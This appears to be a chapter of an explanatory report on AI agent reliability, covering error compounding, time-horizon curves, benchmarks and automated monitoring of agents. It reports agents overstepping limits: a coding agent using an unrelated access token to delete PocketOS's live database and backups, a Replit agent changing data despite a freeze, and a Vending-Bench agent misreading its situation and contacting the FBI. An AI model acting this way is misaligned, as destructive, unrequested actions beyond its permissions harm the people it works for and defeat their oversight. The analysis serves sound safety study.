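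An AI agent's actions may also be harder to stop or undo. The exchanges' rules let them cancel trades between other parties, but nobody has that authority over an email in a customer's inbox or a file on another company's server. Knight's router could not look for another way to trade after being blocked, whereas a persistent agent blocked from deleting a volume might look for another way to delete it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, and that oversight is especially difficult when several agents interact at superhuman speed.

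### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

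The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted them too. Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Speed wasn't the main cause of the loss, even though it took only nine seconds. If the agent had waited an hour before each step, it would still have sent the command unless somebody reading its actions had stopped it. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the loss at any speed. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could do anything else.

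Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process steered people towards more access than they needed. Both agree that the token in this incident had far too much access.

They also agree that the command took effect at once. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, did not. If it had, an alarm raised after ten minutes would have left nearly two days to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to its API.

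The missing window probably put human users at risk too. Eleven days earlier, according to the help request *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer had deleted the wrong live volume with the same command. The customer called it their own mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

PocketOS was luckier, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by Monday 27 April. But on the Saturday, people had arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and recovering the database couldn't change that. A single action by an agent can therefore cause some harm that people can reverse later and some that they can't.

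When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such accounts are weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the agent acted on both a false belief and a sub-goal that nobody had given it, since Crane hadn't asked it to delete anything.

An earlier and better-known deletion also involved an agent with more access than it should have had. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent was evidently still able to make them.

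### If machines do the supervising

One answer is to have software supervise agents, since it can act as fast as they do. The exchange's five-second pause is a good argument for this, and Anthropic's screening of more than a billion agent actions in a month shows that automated checks can operate at a scale no human team could match. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends this approach, with monitors that either halt an agent or call in a person.

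A monitor can notice a problem almost instantly, and can intervene just as quickly if it has the authority to block actions. That would solve the problem of short gaps if the monitor checks each action before it takes effect. A monitor that reads the record a minute later is still too slow to prevent an irreversible deletion.

The volume of work is harder to eliminate, because monitors send some of it back to people as alarms. Suppose a monitor examines a billion harmless actions in a month and wrongly flags one in a thousand. That is a million false alarms, or over 1,300 an hour. If each took a minute to check, more than 22 people would have to work around the clock. The company could let the monitor handle these cases automatically, but then nobody would catch its mistakes, which either block useful work or let harm through. Partnership on AI similarly says that poorly calibrated monitoring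 may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Experiments can measure how often monitors make such mistakes.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If a monitor halts an agent after it has erased the old copy of a database but before it has finished writing the new one, the company may lose both. When many agents depend on one another, a wave of automatic stops could resemble the withdrawal of traders on 6 May. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding only the actions that depend on the suspect action and letting the others continue. The harness would need a record of which actions depend on which, and that is harder to establish when the agent plans as it goes.

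Complexity remains the hardest of the three problems. A monitor may read a migration plan in seconds, but it can't judge the plan without the right facts. In the PocketOS case, the request contained a valid token, an ordinary delete command and an identifier made of letters and digits. Nothing in the request showed that the volume held live bookings. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have had to look up the volume, or block every deletion it couldn't identify and leave a person to sort out the false alarms.

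## How errors compound over a chain of actions

An agent's mistake does more damage if later steps depend on it. If the cloud agent misreads the label on the customer database, the error will carry over into its savings estimate, its list of volumes to delete and its final report. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to make such a mistake and more later steps that can depend on it.

### Accuracy and repair

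In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is about one in 23,000.

Real agents fix many of their errors. Let *r* be the share of errors that the agent, or something checking its work, catches and fixes before they do harm. Only the remaining errors count against it, so the chance of success becomes

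(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

If *p* is 99% and the agent fixes nine errors in ten, it leaves an uncorrected error in one step out of a thousand. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Without repair, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right to do as well. Recovery matters as much as accuracy because the formula multiplies the error rate by the share of errors left unrepaired, so dividing either by ten has the same effect.

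The average value of *r* doesn't distinguish between noisy and silent errors. A mistyped command is a noisy error, because it produces an error message that prompts the agent to try again. The misread label is a silent error, which gives no sign that anything is wrong when the agent makes it. An agent that already fixes all its noisy errors would save time by making fewer of them, but it would complete more tasks only if it made fewer silent errors or noticed more of them.

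Repair can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a checker fixes nine in ten of those errors but also spoils one in every 200 correct steps. About 0.6% of steps end up wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 55%. It would be 90% if the checker never spoiled a correct step.

### When one mistake leads to another

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a setting in which the steps aren't independent. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do at the edge of the road. If the program drifts there, it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it somewhere even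 less familiar.

Suppose the program chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. A run lasts *T* steps, and each step can cost at most 1. Two observations limit how much worse than the expert the program can do:

1. The chance that it makes at least one mistake during the run is at most ε*T*.
2. After its first mistake, its record in the expert's situations no longer guarantees anything. At worst, the mistake comes at the start and every step goes wrong, which costs *T*.

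Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of at most ε*T*². If the run is twice as long, the program is up to twice as likely to make a mistake and a mistake can spoil twice as many steps, so the limit is four times as high.

If a program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and errors are independent, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the averages are about 5 and 19. Either way, about 90% of 100-step runs are flawless. The other 10% usually contain one mistake when errors are independent, and dozens when the first mistake makes every later step wrong.

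The obvious remedy is to train the program in the situations that its own mistakes create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to do this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The program trains on the expert's recordings.
2. It acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action.
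3. It adds these labelled situations to its training data and trains again on everything collected so far.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, and the designers keep the best version.

Under certain assumptions, this lowers the limit on the extra cost to *u*ε*T* plus a constant. ε measures errors in the situations that the program itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 3 and ε is 0.1%, the part that grows with length is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, compared with 10 and 40 under the original limit.

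The improvement depends on *u* staying small. A driver can steer back from the edge of the road within a few steps, so one wrong turn adds little. But if one wrong action ruins everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the quadratic growth returns. For example, if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, no expert who takes over afterwards can restore it.

DAgger also requires an expert to label the program's mistakes over many rounds of training, and a program that can learn the right response to all of them. The proof assumes unlimited practice runs in each round and a strongly convex measure of error, roughly one with a single, distinct minimum.

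A program that learns only from recordings can still avoid quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with a logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the program applies one rule at every step. For a given number of recordings, the guaranteed limit on how much worse the program does than the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The proof puts a limit on the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If the expert's choices are partly random, however, quadratic growth can be unavoidable without further conditions.

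So ε*T*² is a worst case, and a particular agent may do much better. A language model first learns by imitating text, but reinforcement learning then trains it in situations its own actions produced. This resembles DAgger, except that a score replaces the expert's corrections. An agent trained this way has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but only from the kinds that arose in training and lowered its score.

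### LeCun's argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the independent-steps model to argue that current kinds of language models are doomed. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun supposes that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. His slide with this formula includes the condition "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

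If *e* were 1%, half of all answers would contain an error by about the seventieth token, or within a few sentences. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and identifies three premises behind it: the error rate is the same for every token, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

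The weakest premise is that errors are unrecoverable. As *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out, a model that reasons in writing can notice a wrong answer and correct it. The chance that its current answer is wrong then falls as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula still gives the chance that the text contains no wrong token, but a principal usually needs only the final result to be correct.

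Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which a system that goes off track has some chance of returning at every step. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance of returning at each step once it is off. Over a long run, it will be on track 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11). A second agent makes errors at the same rate, but fixes nine in ten immediately and never fixes the rest. Its chance of success is about the same after 100 steps, at 90%, but falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, when the first agent still has a 91% chance of being on track.

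On a long task, further chances for an agent to find an error it missed matter a great deal. A test that runs every hour provides such chances, and so does later checking the agent's notes against the company's records. These chances help only if the agent can still undo the damage.

A constant error rate is also a doubtful assumption. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens are easy to get right from the text around them, and that only about 5% to 10% depend on distant context. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is about one in 23,000. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk and the rest are always right, the chance is about 40%.

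This slows the decay but doesn't stop it. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer is about one in 8,500. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may level off, since even a book-length argument relies on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. Their assumption also seems less likely to hold for the cloud agent, which keeps encountering new volumes, prices and error messages all weekend.

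When errors are not independent, long chains of actions can fail more often than independence would predict, as well as less often. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models of that year repetitive exercises to do without tools, such as adding long numbers or replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. If errors were independent, doubling the length of an exercise would square the success rate. The success rate fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and exercise. It stayed high up to a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 items, and then collapsed. An agent with tools could avoid this problem by writing a short program.

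One possible reason errors compound is that they stay in the text a model reads and make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a formula in which the error rate grows like compound interest. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% per step, it reaches 0.7% by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

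LeCun's conclusion that long answers must go wrong doesn't follow without his premises. But the replies to his argument don't show that agents are reliable on long tasks either. Whether they are depends on how their success rates change as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analyzed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering. He used the hazard rate from survival analysis, which here is an agent's chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given that it hasn't failed so far. He proposed that this rate is roughly constant, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute.

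With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under the same assumption, its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

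The constant rate would make sense if a task were a series of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole. This is the independent-steps model with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord took the model's rough fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The predictions were close but not exact. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Human performance fitted less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours. They succeeded more than 20% of the time.

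### A hazard rate that falls

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve. This curve allows the hazard rate to change with task length. An agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 · (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is the shape of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the result is 50% whatever the value of *k*. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1 the rate falls with length, and if *k* is above 1 it rises.

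Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. Ord gives typical values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the length doubles. More capable models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but *k* changed little as models improved.

The table shows this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The column for 0.37 shows an agent with the same horizon and a curve shaped like the one for humans. The last column uses a log-logistic curve, which METR fits to its results.

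| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 76% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | Half a second | 3.6 minutes |

For a 24-hour task, *t*/*h* is 2. If *k* is 0.6, 2^*k* is about 1.52, and one half to the power 1.52 is 35%. The 99% horizon is the value of *t* at which S(*t*) is 0.99.

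Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one means more success on long tasks but less on short ones. The agent completes a two-day task 20% of the time instead of 6%, but it fails one-hour tasks more than twice as often. The half-second figure is too speculative to take literally because it comes from extending a curve far below the 12-hour horizon that anchors it. The other 99% horizons have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

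In a log-logistic curve, the odds of failure grow by the same factor each time the task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this factor averaged about 1.8 in METR's original tests, and the table uses that value. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but differ for very short tasks. Ord reports that the fitted log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull does. The gap in the table is about sixfold because its two curves use typical values and aren't fitted to the same results.

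Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from a 12-hour horizon whether to trust the agent with ten minutes of work or 37 seconds. It would have to test the agent on many short tasks of the kind it has in mind.

### Falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

Even if the curve is right, the hazard rate may not fall during any individual task. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, and the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour. The other half are hard, and its chance of failing is 50% an hour. Among the tasks still running, the average failure rate is 30% in the first hour. By the fifth hour it falls to 13%, even though the rate for each task stays the same, because the agent has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks.

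Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that in a model where tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted *k* of 0.6 is compatible with any *k* from 0.6 upwards within each task. The hazard rate during a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which.

Repeating the same tasks can help test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, attempting a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as attempting one two-hour task of the same difficulty. If agents complete both one-hour attempts more often than they complete the two-hour task, the second hour must be riskier than the first, and if they do so less often, it must be safer.

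Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older set of results, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

The test assumes that runs are independent, that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty per hour as short ones, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues. METR's data can't verify these assumptions. Zhao also notes that human time might be only a loose measure of difficulty, which could make the hazard rate appear to rise. The evidence doesn't settle whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a task.

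This matters more to a supervisor than to someone deciding which tasks to delegate. For tasks that resemble METR's, the fitted curve can still predict how many of a given length an agent will complete. But if the cloud agent got through Saturday, Hamilton's result is not a reason to watch it less closely on Sunday. Experiments that follow agents step by step through long runs give more direct evidence.

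### Human hours and agent steps

In all these curves, task length is human working time, as in METR's time horizons, not the number of steps the agent takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures this time. Several software engineers attempt each task, typically for a total of about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of this kind and used an expert's figure instead. The calculation ignores how long the AI takes.

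Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. The two measures can differ widely. The cloud agent might use one short program to rename 3,000 files, a job that would take a person all day, and then need 40 steps to get through a login page that a person would finish in a minute.

We therefore can't calculate an agent's error rate per step from its time horizon alone. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 12 human hours and a constant hazard rate. If it takes 20 steps for each hour of human work, it makes about one fatal error in every 350 steps. If it takes 200 steps, it makes about one in every 3,500.

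Tasks that take people longer aren't always much harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

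## What long agent runs show about compounding errors

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent errs at the same rate at every step and never recovers. Experiments that follow agents step by step contradict both assumptions. Some models err more often after making a mistake, some agents recover, and one system completed a million steps without an error.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

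*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests language models on an easy but long task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model already has all the facts and the plan, so a wrong total means it made a mistake in carrying out the plan.

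Sinha and colleagues also calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given accuracy if errors are independent and the model never corrects one. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is nearly 700. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Progress can seem to stall on short tests while models become able to complete longer tasks.

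In the experiment, accuracy fell as the turns went on. The researchers first told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the rate on the first turn.

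Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. When the earlier answers contained errors, accuracy fell in both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

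Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. It may also have helped that the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they wrote for each new turn didn't refer back to previous answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their own answers didn't fully remove it. Deleting the earlier history reduced it.

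However, deleting an agent's history is a risky remedy. The cloud agent would lose the record of its mistakes, but it might also lose the company's rule about backups, as models did in Chen's experiments with summarised conversations.

Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed at more than six additions without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and any agent with a calculator could do the task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also causes failures in more realistic tests, such as simulated housework and online shopping.

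### Losing track of the task

In *World Model Science*, written for a May 2027 conference, Song and Cai studied another way errors can connect. They used records of agents' actions to infer what each agent seemed to believe about its task, and compared this with the task's true state at every step. In simulated retail customer service, the errors clustered rather than occurring at random.

Agents often kept taking valid actions after their understanding of the task had become wrong. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) also reports that agents generally lost track of the situation before they attempted impossible actions. A supervisor who watches for failed commands would therefore notice the problem late, if at all. For example, after the cloud agent misreads the label, every command it sends may be valid, including the one that deletes the customer database.

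In simulated housework, agents recovered from false beliefs fairly easily. When Song and Cai deliberately put agents under stress in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse almost perfectly, but the pressure that arose naturally in the retail task predicted it only modestly.

### What happens as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way to find where agents fail. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task count as longer. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions.

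HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. The first is to add steps that the agent can't skip, such as another permission check before it changes a file or another filter in a database query. The second is to join separate tasks. A simulated robot might have to stack some cubes and then line up some spheres, while checking that it hasn't knocked the cubes over.

The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots. As tasks got longer, success rates typically held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a slight increase in length on website tasks, and later on operating system and database tasks. On robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start.

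If the error rate per step were constant, the success rate would fall fastest at the start, when it is highest, because each added step removes the same fraction of it. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that the risk per step rises as runs get longer. But each extension can add a different number of steps, so the curves alone don't establish this.

Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven types, three of which occur mainly in long tasks:

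- Catastrophic forgetting means that the agent stops heeding an instruction that is still in its text. After a user tells it never to touch the payments data, it later proposes removing an index from the payments tables.
- In a memory limitation, the information is no longer in the text at all. An agent comparing contributors to a project scrolls so far that the first people's figures drop out.
- History error accumulation starts with one mistake that later work inherits. An agent forgets to filter deleted records out of a table, and every analysis built on that table gives inflated results.

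The other four types are misreading the instruction, making a false assumption, planning badly, and failing to notice a change in the environment. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, their chart of the failure types combines tasks of every length, so it shows how common each type was overall, not how much it grew as tasks got longer. A language model classified the failures. It agreed well with a human expert on 40 sample runs, and better than two human experts agreed with each other on a shared set of 40.

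### Running a vending machine

Many benchmarks end when the agent finishes a task, but *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) had agents keep a simulated vending machine business running. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices, and instructed a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most models had five runs.

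| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Only the two best models made money in most of their five runs, o3-mini in four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three. In its best run, Claude tracked its stock and average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends.

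In its shortest run, the same model treated an order as delivered while it was still on its way, so the second agent couldn't fill the machine. Claude also got the rules wrong, concluding that ten days without sales would end the business. It sent urgent emails to executives who didn't exist and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The episode began with a small error about a delivery date, which Claude could have corrected by waiting.

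Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered from such breakdowns. They also found no clear link between the breakdowns and when an agent's memory filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to be the cause.

These models are old, but newer ones have similar trouble in a comparable test. In *MerchantBench* (2026), agents run an online shop, and some gradually stop managing it and fail to follow up on earlier decisions. On its measure of sustained activity, the human operators scored 100%, while the agents ranged from 10.6% to 99.4% with one harness and from 17.8% to 66.1% with another. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that Vending-Bench now has a version that lasts a simulated year and another in which several agents compete.

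### Why the average can mislead a supervisor

Suppose one cloud agent always saves 15%, while another saves 20% in three runs out of four and collapses in the fourth, saving nothing. Both average 15%, but they need different kinds of supervision. A supervisor can look at almost any run of the first agent and decide whether 15% is good enough. The second agent needs little supervision most of the time, but somebody has to stop it in one run out of four, and the supervisor can't identify that run from the average.

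When an agent's runs either go well or collapse, testing can also easily miss the collapses. If an agent collapses in one run out of five, a company that tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing no collapse. If it collapses in one run out of twenty, there is a 36% chance of twenty good runs in a row, and by then the supervisor may well have stopped checking.

If a company can recognise a collapsed run before it does lasting harm, it can abandon that run and start again. If runs are independent, an agent that collapses a quarter of the time will collapse twice in a row only one time in sixteen. Restarting wouldn't help with an agent whose work is always slightly worse than it should be. So the value of supervision depends heavily on whether failing runs look different from good ones while they are still under way.

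### Signs that a run is failing

One possible sign is that an agent notices a problem and carries on regardless. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others. One rule of the task was that nothing influences a variable called U. The agent's analysis produced two arrows pointing to U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the rule. It then reversed the arrows without investigating why the analysis had gone wrong, and failed the task.

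Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for this pattern in the records of 44 coding runs by a Qwen model and flagged 16 of them. Fifteen of the flagged runs failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). But counting words such as "however" and "wait" predicted failure about as well. In 43 runs by a Gemma model, 75% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning to examine.

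The warning also came late. In the flagged Qwen runs that failed, the first flag appeared 84% of the way through, with a median of nine steps left. That might be enough to stop a final deletion but not to save a weekend's work. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked whether the flagged passages fit their definition.

An agent can also reach the right answer and then undo it. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 coding runs with the fixes that human programmers had made. With two of the three harnesses they tested, more capable models edited the right functions but produced a faulty fix in 60–69% of their failures.

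The researchers examined 914 failures of this kind from one harness and classed 39.7% as coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. In most of these cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times but kept none of those edits. In another 97 cases, it overwrote an edit that resembled the correct one, often only partially. In five cases, the overwritten edit was exactly the human programmers' fix. When Kim and colleagues submitted those five discarded fixes, all passed the tests.

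Longer runs collapsed more often, with a rate of 21.7% in the shortest quarter of these failed runs and 63.7% in the longest. Length may not have caused the collapse, since an agent that keeps undoing its own edits also takes more steps. The risk of overwriting a nearly correct fix was the same in short and long runs, so a crowded memory probably doesn't explain that kind of failure.

Monitoring an agent's tool calls could help detect failures without relying on its written reasoning. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes measuring how unpredictable an agent's recent sequence of tool calls is to detect a "meltdown", in which the agent starts looping, contradicting itself or inventing results.

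Most of this evidence comes from runs much shorter than a weekend. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs that it calls long-horizon, and they average 10 to 33 steps, depending on the benchmark. An agent that works for a day may fail in ways that rarely appear in a 30-step run.

### A million steps without an error

A system called MAKER is the best counterexample to the idea that long chains of steps must fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take a few dozen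 moves.

MAKER works in three steps:

1. It treats every move as a separate task. Each call to the model includes only what that move requires, so the model never sees a long history of earlier moves or mistakes.
2. It asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is a set number of votes ahead of every other answer.
3. It discards badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have reasoned badly too.

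If each vote is right with probability *p*, all the wrong votes agree, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time. With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, so the system would complete the puzzle only about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would succeed 99% of the time. The extra reliability takes little extra computation, since reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per move on average. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

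The method needs somebody to divide the task into steps beforehand, and MAKER's designers also supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle. Each step must be small enough that the model is likely to get it right and that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If 60% of votes go to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of a mistake to 84%. Voting would therefore not help the cloud agent if most copies of the model misread a misleading label in the same way.

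How much work each vote covers also matters. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when a model had to do many additions in one turn. MAKER votes on every move, before a mistake can affect the next move.

The cloud agent could use this approach for some of its work, such as checking thousands of volumes against a written retention date, one at a time, with several votes on each. The approach is harder to use for deciding which services the company can do without, because the steps depend on what the agent finds and there may be no single right answer to vote for.

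### Whether more agents help

Agents that work together can catch one another's mistakes or spread them. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, and each has a 1% chance of error. If any error spoils the result and nobody checks, the job fails 9.6% of the time, nearly ten times the error rate of a single agent. If a coordinator catches three errors out of four, the failure rate drops to about 2.5%.

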